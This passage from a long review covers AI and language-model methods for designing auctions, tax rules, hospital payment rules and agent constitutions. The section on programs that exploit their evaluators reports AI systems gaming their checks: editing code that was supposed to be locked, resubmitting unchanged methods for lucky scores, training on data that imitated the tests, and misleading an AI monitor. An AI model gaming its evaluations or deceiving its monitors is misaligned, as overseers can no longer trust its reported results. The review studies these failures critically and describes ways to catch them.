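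One evolved rule splits the people into a left half and a right half and puts a facility at the weighted median of each, where the weights set how much each person counts. This is strategyproof for the five people and the weights used in training. Thach and colleagues read the code and saw that it isn't strategyproof in general. In their counterexample, rescaled here to a street, six people live at blocks 0, 1, 10, 11, 12 and 13, and the first three each count five times as much as each of the others. If everyone is honest, the facilities go to blocks 1 and 12, and the person at block 10 walks two blocks. If that person claims to live at 11.5, they join the right half, where their weight moves the facility to 11.5, and they walk only a block and a half.

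The model's own summary of the rule would not have revealed this. It mentions clustering people by proximity and "elements of clustering and optimization", but the code just splits an ordered list in two.

In four of the 12 settings that Thach and colleagues tested with five people and at least two facilities, the best evolved rule had the same cost, to five decimal places, as the optimal rule that ignores truthfulness, and its measured regret was above zero. They don't discuss this, but the search had probably found the untruthful optimum, which passed because its regret was within the tolerance. In one of these settings, a person could gain 0.004 on average by lying, more than a sixth of the average cost of 0.023. With the tolerance set to zero, the evolved rules still generally beat the alternatives, but checking ten random lies is a weak test of truthfulness. A fix like Liu and colleagues'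 would have made the untruthful rule either truthful or worthless.

### A simulated hospital

Hospitals in many countries receive a fixed payment for each case, set by the patient's diagnosis group, so they have a reason to report patients as sicker than they are. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator called Medi-Sim for studying how hospital staff respond to such rules. An administrator sets the rules, and several care teams respond. They can exaggerate a patient's condition to claim a higher payment (false coding), favour easy patients, delay expensive ones, vary the effort they put into treatment, and change their triage (whom they accept and who gets a bed).

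Each team acts on a weighted sum:

α × (revenue − cost) + β × (patients' health) + bonus − fatigue

The administrator sets α, the weight on profit, and β, the weight on quality. Wang and colleagues varied both from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which makes an 11-by-11 grid. They simulated each combination 30 times with different random seeds, for 200 periods each. Four combinations show the range of outcomes:

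| Incentives | α | β | False coding | Complex patients rejected | Simple patients rejected | Final funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 0 | 1.4% | 54.2% | 30.1% | 23 |
| Mostly profit | 0.8 | 0.2 | 22.6% | 18.2% | 0.0% | 5,452 |
| Mostly quality | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.7% | 2.6% | 7.8% | 15 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.0% | 15.7% | 0.2% | 3,487 |

In the balanced setting, teams delayed 29% of complex patients and only 1% of simple ones. Their measured performance had a −0.66 correlation with patients' true health, so the teams that scored best tended to do the least good. The performance score adds points for health and subtracts points for waiting, rejections and cost. Across the grid, average health varied only between 0.95 and 1.02, while average cost varied between about 8 and 16. Even with a smaller weight on cost, a team could probably raise its score much more by avoiding expensive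 patients than by treating people well. Larger bonuses made this worse, with the correlation falling from −0.45 to −0.84 as the bonus pool grew from 0 to 15.

In the balanced setting, raising the audit rate cut false coding from 63.6% to 0.1%, but with false coding closed off, the selection of easy patients more than doubled. The audits would have looked like a complete success in an evaluation that measured only billing accuracy.

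Wang and colleagues checked that the simulator reproduces the direction of nine known findings about real hospitals. The match is weaker support than it seems, because they took the five responses from the same field of research as the findings. The simulated teams react to incentives through fixed formulas and don't work out a best strategy. The simulator shows how a rule that blocks one response can encourage another, but its numbers are not estimates for any real hospital.

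### Searching for hospital rules

Wang and colleagues then used OpenEvolve to search for better rules. They started the search from nine hand-written programs and restricted it to a small language in which a program can only assign formulas to a fixed list of fields. The administrator's part has 11 fields, such as α, β, the bonus pool and the weights in the performance score. Formulas can use only eight functions, including minimum, maximum and rounding. The search could not change the audit rate, the supply of patients or the calculation of results.

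One search maximised profit alone. Another used a mixed objective that combined the logarithm of the hospital's funds with its reputation and subtracted penalties for unsafe waiting, false coding, rejections, delays to complex patients and insolvency. The mixed objective also penalised results that varied a lot between random seeds. The table gives results on new random seeds. Scores for the two objectives are on different scales.

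| Objective | Program | Score | Patients rejected | False coding | Final funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Hand-written for profit | 121.8 | 6.8% | 75.8% | 7,288 |
| Profit | After search | 122.0 | 6.8% | 80.7% | 7,354 |
| Mixed | Hand-written for profit | 13.58 | 6.8% | 75.8% | 7,288 |
| Mixed | Best hand-written program | 13.61 | 5.8% | 0% | 5,446 |
| Mixed | After search | 13.88 | 3.3% | 0% | 5,481 |

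The profit search increased false coding, which its objective rewarded. Wang and colleagues report that, compared with the program written for profit, the search under the mixed objective eliminated false coding, halved rejections and kept most of the funds. But the best hand-written program had already eliminated false coding and kept nearly as much money. Compared with that program, the search cut rejections from 5.8% to 3.3% and added less than 1% to the funds, while waiting times rose slightly.

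### Changing the rules or changing the staff

The search could also edit five formulas that determine how the simulated staff behave. One of them decides how the hospital's coder reports a patient. The coder gives each possible billing group a score and picks the highest. In the winning program, this score includes the term

−100 × (1 if the exaggeration is above 0.20, otherwise 0)

which is large enough to stop the coder ever choosing such a group. Wang and colleagues write that this term is what drives false coding to exactly zero.

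The winning program gets honest billing by making the coders honest, whereas a payment rule is supposed to get it through incentives. A tax planner could eliminate evasion in the same way, by giving its simulated taxpayers a strong dislike of it. A real administrator could issue the term as an instruction, but the term depends on the gap between a patient's true condition and the reported one, and an administrator who could see that gap would not need audits.

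None of the published searches kept the staff's formulas fixed, so the exact share of the gain that came from the rules is unknown. The published winning program sets α to 0.5 and β between 0.35 and 0.55. On the original grid, where the staff's formulas were fixed, false coding was 8% near these values and never fell much below 1% at any setting. The comparison is rough, because the coder on the grid chose partly at random and the one in the search did not, but it suggests that much of the gain came from the edit to the coder.

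The lower rejection rate probably owes more to the administrator's rules. The winning program kept the neutral starting program's formulas for effort, acceptance, delay and beds, and gave rejections a heavy weight in the performance score. But the search probably doesn't deserve much credit for the lower rate. A longer run started from the neutral program, which rejected only 2.2% of patients, and the search raised this to about 5% as it improved the overall score. All three improvements it found in that run changed the staff's formulas, and one changed nothing else.

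Wang and colleagues list the editable formulas openly and call the search a feasibility demonstration. They argue that the edits only adjust how strongly staff react to fixed signals, without adding a new kind of provider, but a penalty of 100 is more than an adjustment. The participant model might have been inaccurate from the start, and the search could have made it less accurate. Running the winning administrative rules with the original staff formulas would show how much the rules achieve by themselves.

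### Programs that exploit their evaluators

Medi-Sim's search used only edits that its designers had permitted. In the following cases, which come from fields other than market and mechanism design, similar search methods exploited faults in the evaluator.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes using OpenEvolve, the software behind Medi-Sim, to search for rules that decide which parts of a text a language model should keep in its limited working memory. One evolved program kept everything and scored well without solving the problem, because the evaluator had not checked that the selection fitted within the memory limit. A later program got a similar result by changing code that was supposed to be locked. OpenEvolve marks which code may change, but it doesn't enforce the marks when the model submits its changes as edits to an existing program.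 Medi-Sim adds its own check that candidates change only the permitted fields.

AlphaEvolve's users have had similar trouble. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), one evolved program created its own type of list and redefined what the list's length meant. A second AI agent warned users about common loopholes before a search began, but programs often found others. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. They also found unintended exploits, and the evolved programs improved less on the final tests than their scores during the search had suggested.

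Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in their mathematical work, which they attribute partly to leaky verifiers. A problem might require a function to be positive everywhere, while the verifier checks it only at certain points. A program can then score well with a function that is negative between those points. Truthfulness must also hold everywhere, and Thach and colleagues' evaluator checks it with ten lies per person. Liu and colleagues' fix checks in much finer steps of 0.00001, but it could still miss a flaw that fits between them.

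AI systems can also exploit noise in a score. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports on AI agents built at Anthropic to look for training methods that make small language models behave better. The researchers excluded 39 of the agents' 1,601 proposed methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. One agent reasoned that, since scoring was a lottery, replication was "the rational move". Ten cases involved training data that imitated the tests, and eight involved misleading the AI monitor that approved proposals. Some cases fell into more than one category.

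Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its group, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so agents that tried harder could be more difficult to catch.

Noise can inflate the score of the program a search selects, even if no agent intends to exploit it. If scores have a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring of ten identical programs will appear about 1.5 points better than it is, on average. Mechanism searches have this problem because they score candidates on sampled bids or random seeds. Liu and colleagues reduce it by testing the final program on new samples, as do Wang and colleagues.

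A single program with an inflated score can also ruin the rest of a search. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that such a program can dominate the selection of parents, so its trick spreads through later rounds. The paper's system, Vesper, has a separate AI agent read each program and remove suspected cheats before they can become parents. The agent can do this because the programs are readable code, but it can make mistakes.

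### What a restricted language rules out

Some tricks become impossible if the model has less to write. Thach, Sha and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, looked for ways to choose public projects when a city lets its residents vote on spending. The model writes only a function that gives each project a priority. Hand-written code then funds projects in that order, skipping any that no longer fit the budget, so no function can overspend. One evolved function was

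√(share of voters who approve) / (1 + cost/budget)

With a budget of 100, a park that costs 95 and has 50% approval gets a priority of 0.36, while a bench that costs 10 and has 40% approval gets 0.57. The bench is funded first, which leaves 90 for other projects, too little for the park. The usual method ranks projects by approval alone, so it would spend nearly the whole budget on the park.

However, the language does not stop a function from exploiting the score. The score is total welfare, minus 1 if a measure of fairness falls below a threshold, so it gives no credit for exceeding the threshold. The measure is based on whether each group of voters gets at least as much as it could have bought with its share of the budget. On 225 large votes, the evolved rules achieved 81% of the maximum welfare and a fairness of 0.90, compared with 80% and 0.93 for the closest established fair rule.

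A restricted language also limits what a search can find. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, point out that automated mechanism design can produce unfamiliar rules, but only "within a supplied mechanism language and participant model". This is why the divorcing couple's program could not find a buyout. A program in Medi-Sim can change how much cost counts in the performance score, but it can't add a separate payment for complex patients or a right to appeal against a rejection. The starting programs matter as well. When Wang and colleagues started the search from the neutral program alone, it found nothing better.

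Gurney and Morstatter also show that a score can miss differences in ownership altogether. In their simulation, 16 software agents sell a planning service, and someone makes an exact copy of each agent's skill. Under one set of rules, the copy is a new supplier that owns the skill and keeps its earnings. Under another, the original agent owns the copy and licenses it out. Under a third, the copy is a successor that shares the original's duties. The simulation completed the same 64 tasks under all three, by the same routes and in the same time. An evaluator that scored only the work would rank the three sets of rules equally, although they differ in who owns the copy and who gets paid.

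## Language models that propose rules for simulated people, 2025 and 2026

A language model can propose a rule directly, as a list of tax rates or a page of instructions, without writing a program. It can also simulate the people who live under the rule. The AI Economist's simulated workers learned everything by trial and error, whereas a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about how people work, spend and complain about tax. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* calls such a simulated person *Homo silicus*, after the *Homo economicus* of textbooks. The paper proposes giving the model money, information and preferences, then watching what it does.

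### Workers with biographies

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates 100 workers, each played by a language model, under a tax planner that is also a language model. Each worker has a skill level drawn from a distribution fitted to American census data and chooses how many hours a week to work. Income is skill times hours. Each worker's prompt also includes a biography, such as that of a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes are "a punishment for success" or a 45-year-old teacher who considers tax a civic duty.

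The planner reads a summary of incomes and utilities, its recent scores and the best tax schedule so far. At the start of each tax year, it replies with a change to the rate in each of the seven American tax brackets. The workers then have 128 rounds to adjust their hours, and the new score goes into the planner's next prompt. The simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers. The planner learns only through the text it reads, so the wording of the prompt affects its results. When the researchers removed the instruction to settle on rates that had worked, the planner reached 63% of the best known welfare instead of 85%.

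The planner's objective is

Σ uᵢ/zᵢ

where *uᵢ* is a worker's utility and *zᵢ* is the same worker's income before tax. Dividing by income gives poorer workers more weight, but workers choose their own incomes, so the weights change when the tax does. Suppose a worker earns 100 and has a utility of 50, which adds 0.5 to the score. If a higher tax makes the worker cut their earnings to 50 and lowers their utility to 40, they add 0.8. The worker is worse off, the economy produces less, and the score has gone up. Karten and colleagues don't discuss this. Pre-tax incomes stayed stable in their runs, so their planner probably didn't exploit it, but a stronger one might.

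In the main version, utility depends on money, effort and whether the worker is satisfied with the tax, which the language model decides in character. The entrepreneur, who earns about $180,000, wants to keep at least 65% of the next dollar and pay less than 25% overall, and declares itself satisfied when it keeps 68% and pays 22%. This comes close to the norm, missing from the AI Economist, that people may keep a reasonable share of what they earn. But here violating the norm is only a penalty that the planner can trade against other things, and dividing by income makes the penalty count for less when the worker is rich.

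The planner's tax schedule scored 93% higher than the American one. Karten and colleagues set the penalty for dissatisfaction so that rates one bracket out of line with a worker's wishes would halve that worker's utility. Turning every worker from dissatisfied to satisfied could therefore almost double the score without giving anybody more money or leisure. The researchers don't say how much of the 93% came from this, but they show one worker whose penalty almost disappeared by the end of the run.

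A schedule the researchers label "Saez" did better still, at 114% above the American one. They could not estimate a single elasticity for this economy, so they started from the planner's schedule, tried nearby alternatives and kept the best. In a simpler economy with three brackets and no satisfaction penalty, they did use Saez's formula, again starting from the planner's answer. The "Saez" schedule did better than the planner's in both economies, although the paper's abstract describes the planner as improving on Saez.

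The biographies also have less effect than they appear to, and mainly affect who is satisfied. When a worker's utility falls after a cut in hours, the prompt includes that fact and an instruction to work more hours. Almost any program that moves towards higher utility would respond the same way.

In another version, the workers elect one of themselves as planner each year. With three workers, two kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility than they did. In its published reasoning, one candidate recommends a platform that "keeps my reinvestment margin high while sounding fair to the median voter". With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped or drifted with each new schedule.

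### A planner with total freedom

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulates 50 households over 120 months. Each month, a language model sets a household's willingness to work and the share of its income and savings it spends. Wages and prices rise when demand exceeds supply and fall when it doesn't. Every three months, the households review their past decisions.

The planner receives every household's income and wealth, its own past rates, and recent figures for productivity and equality. The researchers asked it for rates that "build a society that you consider best for society" and gave it "the total freedom to adjust the rates", without telling it to maximise productivity or equality. They then scored the results on equality times productivity, the AI Economist's objective.

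So the model's training, not the prompt, determined what counted as good. One advantage is that a language model may follow norms that its designers forgot to write down, because its training text describes them. The AI Economist's rates sometimes fell as income rose, but in the prompt that Wang and colleagues print, the planner's latest rates rise steadily from 10% to 45%, much like an ordinary progressive tax. The disadvantage is that nobody can check a tax schedule against a norm that exists only in a model's training, and another model may have learned a different norm.

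TaxAgent did about as well as the Saez and American tax schedules for 40 months and then did better. It also did better in the long run with two other language models as planner, although its score slipped after month 100 with GPT-4o.

There are three reasons to doubt this result. The paper defines productivity as average wealth, which rises when households save more, even if they produce nothing extra. The printed prompt lists productivity figures of about 15 beside household wealth of $29,000 to $294,000, so the planner may have been given a different measure from the one used to score it. The appendix's formula for the Saez schedule raises tax rates when people respond more strongly to tax, whereas Saez found that rates should fall. If the simulation used that formula, TaxAgent outperformed an incorrect version of the Saez schedule.

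The simulated households also behaved strangely when there was no tax. Productivity was at its lowest and unemployment exceeded 10%, compared with 2% to 5% under the three tax systems. Wang and colleagues consider this result realistic, but it could equally mean that the simulated households respond to tax in a way that real ones don't.

| | LLM Economist | TaxAgent |
|---|---|---|
| What the planner was told to maximise | Total utility, with each worker's divided by their pre-tax income | Whatever it considered best for society |
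| What the researchers scored | The same | Equality times productivity |
| What the planner could not do | Move a rate by more than 20 points in a year, or keep the revenue | Set a rate below 0% or above 100%, or keep the revenue |
| Protection for existing holdings | None, and workers have no savings to protect | None written down, but the planner can tax only income |

The 20-point limit only slows the planner down, since it could still raise a rate from 10% to 70% in three moves. TaxAgent's households do have savings, but these are safe only because the planner cannot set a wealth tax. The prompt contains no instruction to leave them alone.

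In *Economic World Model* (2026), the objective is simply GDP. A language model proposes tax and pension policies, tests them in a simulated economy and chooses between them. This produced higher simulated GDP than asking the model for a policy directly. In the tax tasks, total hours worked also rose. GDP includes what people produce in those extra hours but does not subtract the free time they lose.

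### Written rules that evolve

*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) studies rules for groups of language-model agents. The rules form a constitution, a short list of instructions in English that every agent reads. The researchers searched for a good constitution with OpenEvolve, the program that Medi-Sim used to search for hospital rules.

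Six agents live on a small grid for 40 turns. Three collect wood for a shelter, and three collect stone and gems for a market. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" eliminates whichever agent has contributed least. Agents can also attack each other and steal. The evaluator gives each constitution a stability score,

S = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C

where *P* is the completed share of the two projects, *V* is the share of agents still alive at the end, and *C* measures attacks and thefts. A negative score counts as zero.

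The winning constitution had seven rules, in order of priority:

1. Deposit any resource your team needs at once.
2. Keep your contribution above your lowest teammate's.
3. If you carry nothing useful, gather.
4. Move towards whatever your team lacks most.
5. Give spare resources to nearby teammates.
6. Broadcast a message only about a rich find.
7. Don't attack or steal unless another agent has just attacked you.

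The winning rules scored 0.556. A constitution telling agents to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, mostly because the agents spent 62.2% of their actions on social behaviour such as announcing their plans. Under the winning rules, that share was 0.9%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that agents who all follow the same precise rules can predict each other without talking.

They describe the survival term as protecting the worst-off, but the Overseer always eliminates four of the six agents, so *V* can't exceed one-third and every peaceful constitution gets the same 0.1 for it. Rule 2 sounds like advice on staying alive, but some agent always has to be lowest, so if everyone follows the rule, just as many agents die and the survivors have worked harder. The reason given in the full text of Rule 7 for keeping the peace is that doing so "protects score".

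The score also leaves out the researchers' condition that a society has failed if all its survivors belong to one team, because the evaluator only counts survivors. A constitution that led to the elimination of every market worker would lose no points for it.

The published rules make the size of the improvement hard to believe. The two projects need 300 units between them, and the winning constitution reportedly completed 91%. An agent takes one action per turn and gathers one unit at a time. With an elimination every ten turns, the six agents have only 180 turns in total, too few to collect enough even if they only gathered. The paper also reports more deposits per agent (18.3) than gathers (15.3). Either the paper misdescribes the simulator or the simulator credits deposits it shouldn't. If the simulator is wrong, "deposit first" may have won partly by exploiting the fault.

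Kumar and colleagues also compared the search with a constitution that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in one attempt, which scored 0.332. They say Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they published explains the game without mentioning the stability score. The search received that score after every attempt.

In all these experiments, the agents had no say in the constitution. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares evolved constitutions with rules that agents write for themselves by discussion and voting. Evolution produced instructions about behaviour, while discussion produced policies for governing the group. The agents never came up with punishment in thirty runs of discussion.

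### Whether simulated people behave like people

In *HouseholdBench*, Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 32 prediction tasks from six American household surveys. Some tasks asked how households had responded to real events, such as a tax rebate or a lost job. The best model on the numerical questions about such changes, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, had no special training for the task, but its average error was 13.6% smaller than that of a forecast that nothing would change.

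But the models tended to overstate people's reactions. One question asked what share of a permanent 10% rise in income a household would spend or donate. The median household answered 5%, and three leading models predicted 30% to 40%. For unemployed workers, the models instead understated change. About half of these workers were still unemployed a month later, but the models predicted 94% to 100%. Huang and colleagues conclude that language models are not yet fully reliable as simulations of households.

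Models that act as households can err in the other direction. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) set 100 agents to work, trade and run businesses in a simulated Nepalese town. They gave 20 of the agents 5,000 rupees each. Almost two simulated weeks later, those agents still held 96.7% of the money. They had spent 3% or 4% of it, depending on the measure, while estimates for people are typically 20% to 50%. When the number of tourists rose twelvefold, business revenue more than quadrupled, but wages hardly moved and owners changed only 0.3% of their prices.

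The two studies used different models and asked about different kinds of money. Their human figures also differ, since what households say they would spend may not match what people actually spend. Still, if the models spend too much in one setting and too little in another, a designer can't fix a simulation with one standard correction. Regmi and colleagues also found that replacing the language model changed every outcome they measured, while deleting the agents' memories made no detectable difference.

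Simulated people are also more attentive than real people. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) compares how models and people choose between jobs at different wages, and finds that the models don't reproduce human inattention. A tax that works only if people notice a small change in the rate would do better in such a simulation than in real life.

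*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) finds that a group of models can cooperate about as much as a group of people, even though the individual models make different decisions than people do. Such a simulation could forecast average behavior under the existing rules and still be wrong about the effect of a new rule, because a new rule works by changing individual decisions.

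### A guardrail that seemed to work

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, found a serious error in their own market simulation. In the simulation, a language model playing a hotel negotiates with another playing a guest. They wanted to know whether two platform rules, or guardrails, would help. One stops the hotel from learning the guest's budget, urgency and alternatives. The other stops it from forcing extras such as breakfast or a view into the basic price.

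In the first version, the guardrails raised welfare, the combined gain of guest and hotel, for all three sizes of model. But the hotels without guardrails had to offer a single package, which the guest could only accept or refuse. The hotels with guardrails listed extras separately, and a program picked the best combination for the guest. Zhu and Chang reran the test with the same offer format and choice procedure for everyone.

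| Model size | First reported gain | Gain with equal formats and choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | +87.4 | +7.2 |
| 3 billion parameters | +35.0 | −13.9 |
| 14 billion parameters | +28.8 | +23.8 |

Most of the gain for the smallest model had come from the format, and for the middle one the guardrails now made results worse. The remaining gain for the largest model was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and it was measured from only one conversation per guest under each set of rules. The four guests who had seemed to benefit most had an average gain of 229. When Zhu and Chang repeated those conversations three times, the average fell to 37.6, with a margin of error that included zero.

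They also questioned whether there was a problem for the guardrails to solve. Suppose a room costs the hotel 60 and is worth 100 to a guest who has no alternative. Breakfast costs 12 and is worth 20, and a view costs 9 and is worth 5. A hotel that knows all this makes the most money by selling the room with breakfast for 120, a profit of 48. Adding the view would raise its costs by 9 and the price by only 5. No other package creates a larger total gain, so the outcome is already efficient, although the guest gains nothing. The same was true of Crémer and McLean's auction.

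Zhu and Chang confirmed this by replacing the language model with a program that always chose the most profitable offer. With the guardrails, guests then gained 44.0 and hotels lost 68.5, so total welfare fell by 24.5. With a second program, which forced guests to buy extras that cost more to provide than they were worth to the guests, the guardrails raised total welfare by 18.7. Guests gained exactly 44.0 in both cases, so the guardrails would have looked equally successful if only the guests' gains had been reported.

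The language model did not reliably behave like either program. When the researchers told it to press harder for profit, it asked more probing questions but earned 33.8 per conversation instead of 57.5. That test covered only three guests. All the models were also small, and stronger ones might pursue profit more competently.

Zhu and Chang set four conditions for drawing a policy conclusion from a simulated market. The participants must respond to their incentives as the study assumes. The groups being compared must differ only in the rule. The effect must be larger than the variation between repeated runs. The study must report completed sales, each side's gains and the total together. Their first experiment fails the second condition, so they call its result invalid. The corrected experiment hasn't met the first and third conditions, so they call it inconclusive and do not conclude that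 guardrails are useless.

### The same traders under five rules

*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) changed only the trading rules. Language models played four buyers, who valued an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers, who had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85, under five common trading rules. The best outcome is three trades, worth 70 + 45 + 5 = 120. The table shows what percentage of the 120 the models achieved. The average also includes a fourth model, GPT-5 mini.

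| Rule | Average | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone submits a sealed price and a program matches them | 88.6 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Traders arrive in turn and accept or post offers | 71.5 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
| Sellers post prices and buyers choose | 66.5 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
| Buyers post prices and sellers choose | 66.2 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
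| Random pairs each name one price | 56.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

The split of the gains between buyers and sellers also depended on the rules. Buyers got 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted the prices, and 14.3% when buyers did. The side that posted the price got the smaller share because the models tended to post generous prices to make sure of a sale. A designer who tested only for efficiency would see almost no difference between these two rules.

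Which rule performs better also depends on the model. Traders arriving in turn did much better than random pairs when Claude played, and much worse when Gemini did. An automated designer that tested both rules on a single model would recommend the one that performed better with that model. Chupilkin argues that a simulation's trading rules need as much testing and reporting as its agents.

### The case for trying rules on models first

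The strongest argument for these simulations is that the alternatives are slow, expensive or harmful. Kleiner (2025), in *Simulating Tax Policy*, points out that real tax experiments can cost too much and be politically impossible. Each full run of Kumar and colleagues' search cost $50 to $100, a tiny fraction of the cost of training HCMD-zero on human players. Researchers can also repeat a simulation with one detail changed, which is how Zhu and Chang found their own mistake.

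Simulations can also cover situations with no historical data. *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (2026) argues that this makes them useful for studying how workers might respond to new technology. It recommends using simulations to generate and stress-test ideas, as a complement to existing methods.

Some markets will have language models as their real participants. If designers test the rules of such a market with the same models that will trade there, they are testing on the actual population, and human inattention or thrift matters much less.

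Simulation is more useful for finding faults in rules that people will live under than for approving them. The three-worker election showed how two voters could exploit a third, and a designer can take that warning seriously without believing the 25% figure. But a simulation can also make good rules look bad. In Regmi and colleagues' town, a cash grant meant to revive local shops would look almost worthless, because the agents barely spent it. A designer who rejected the grant on that evidence would never learn how people would have used the money.

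## Ways to check a designer's objective

Simulated people can expose a bad rule only after someone has decided what counts as bad. Checking a designer's objective involves three separate questions: whether the mechanism has the properties its designer specified, what it maximises in practice, and whether that is what people wanted.

The program's first design for the divorcing couple gives the husband the painting regardless of what anyone reports. It is strategyproof and achieves the highest total utility possible for a strategyproof design without payments. But an arbitrator who cared only about the husband would have chosen it too, and a wife who owned half the painting would have had little reason to want it. A mathematical proof that the design is strategyproof doesn't show whose interests it serves or whether anyone would accept it.

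### Proving what an auction does

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument against the rules of logic. Lange, Caminati and colleagues (2013), in *A Qualitative Comparison of the Suitability of Four Theorem Provers*, tried four such systems on Vickrey's theorem about second-price auctions. The group then used one of them, Isabelle, on the version of Vickrey's auction that sells several items at once and lets people bid on bundles.

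*Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code* (Caminati, Kerber and colleagues, 2013) proves that every valid set of bids leads to exactly one outcome, that the auction never sells an item twice, and that no bidder's payment is negative. It defines the rule for choosing winners once in textbook style and once as an algorithm, and proves that the two agree. The proof assistant Isabelle then generated working code from the algorithm. This avoids a problem described in *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016), in which programmers introduce errors when they turn a sound design into software.

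One of their examples shows that such a proof doesn't guarantee the seller any revenue. Bidder 1 offers 2 for a pair of items, while bidders 2 and 3 each offer 2 for either item alone. The auction gives one item to bidder 2 and the other to bidder 3, and charges each winner the value that the other bidders lose because that winner took part. The other bidders would get a total value of 2 with or without bidder 2, so bidder 2 pays nothing. The same is true of bidder 3. The seller receives nothing for the two items, although bidder 1 offered 2 for them, and the auction still has every property that the researchers proved.

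The Isabelle work also left out truthfulness. *Computer-aided verification in mechanism design* (2015) points out that it ignores incentives, "arguably the properties at the heart of mechanism design", and still took substantial effort. Later methods could also prove truthfulness, and certified regret provides a similar check for learned auctions, one set of bidders' values at a time.

Language models have since made proofs much faster to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), this project took a few weeks. Claude wrote the proofs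 and a separate program checked them, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

The guarantee is that 239 specific test programs will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. It doesn't rule out other bugs, so an auction program with the same guarantee could still sell to the lowest bidder.

Researchers are also formalizing economic theory. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a library of economics and computer science papers, including some on auctions, that a language model translated into the proof language Lean. By July 2026 the library held 20 complete papers and almost a million lines of code. Garg wrote none of the code. The first 13 papers, with about five more in progress, used tokens worth about $16,000 at list prices. A separate library by Bei and colleagues (2026), also called *EconCSLib*, includes verified results on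 Vickrey's and Myerson's auctions. Human experts check its definitions, which makes it slower to build but easier to trust.

### When the proof is right and the statement is wrong

Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the Lean statement matches what the economist meant. Garg found the most errors in this translation from the economist's meaning to Lean. Sometimes the language model assumed a claim it was supposed to prove. A person need only read a short file of definitions and theorems to check the translation, but hardly anyone had done so. A second language model did most of the checking instead, and it may miss the same errors as the first. Garg admits to being unsure whether the Lean definition of one well-known algorithm is right.

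In *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues measured a similar problem in ordinary software. They rebuilt an existing system in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against conditions written beside it. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of simple tasks. But 94.7% of those contained no condition on what the program should return, so the verifier checked only things like whether the program would stop. Only 1.9% referred to a separately written specification.

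That 1.9% understates the number of useful proofs, because a programmer can write a meaningful condition without referring to a separate document. The researchers' own system requires such a reference, and 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, though some of the failures may have had others. The researchers give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer is at least zero, a program that always returns zero passes.

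Specifications for auctions can be just as weak. A program can satisfy "nobody pays more than they bid" by giving the object to the first person on the list for nothing. If the object were Ada's car, a proof that every bidder ends with a payoff of at least zero would still be correct, even though Ada would lose her car and receive no money.

### Running the tax formula backwards

Sometimes a critic can see what a mechanism does but doesn't know, or doesn't believe, what its designer was aiming for. For income tax, economists have a way to work this out. Saez's formula turns welfare weights into tax rates, and the same formula solved for *G* turns tax rates into welfare weights:

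G(z) = 1 − α(z)e(z) × τ(z)/(1 − τ(z))

As before, *G* is the average weight on everyone who earns more than *z*, τ is the marginal rate, *e* is the elasticity and α describes the income distribution. This version assumes no income effects, meaning that people don't work less just because they are richer.

Suppose *e* is 0.25 and α is 1.5. A rate of 50% gives

G = 1 − 0.375 × 0.5/0.5 = 0.625,

so the government acts as if an extra dollar for people above that income is worth 62.5 cents spread across the population. A rate of 80% gives

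G = 1 − 0.375 × 0.8/0.2 = −0.5.

The rate is more likely a mistake than a sign that this government would pay to make high earners poorer. If the government lowered the rate on a narrow band of income just enough to save everyone above it a dollar, people inside the band would have more reason to work. By the formula, they would pay 1 − G, or $1.50, in extra tax for each dollar the government gave up. High earners and people in the band would both gain, and the government would have 50 cents of each $1.50 left over to share with everyone else.

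The answer depends heavily on the elasticity, which economists dispute:

| Marginal rate | Implied average weight if *e* = 0.1 | If *e* = 0.25 | If *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
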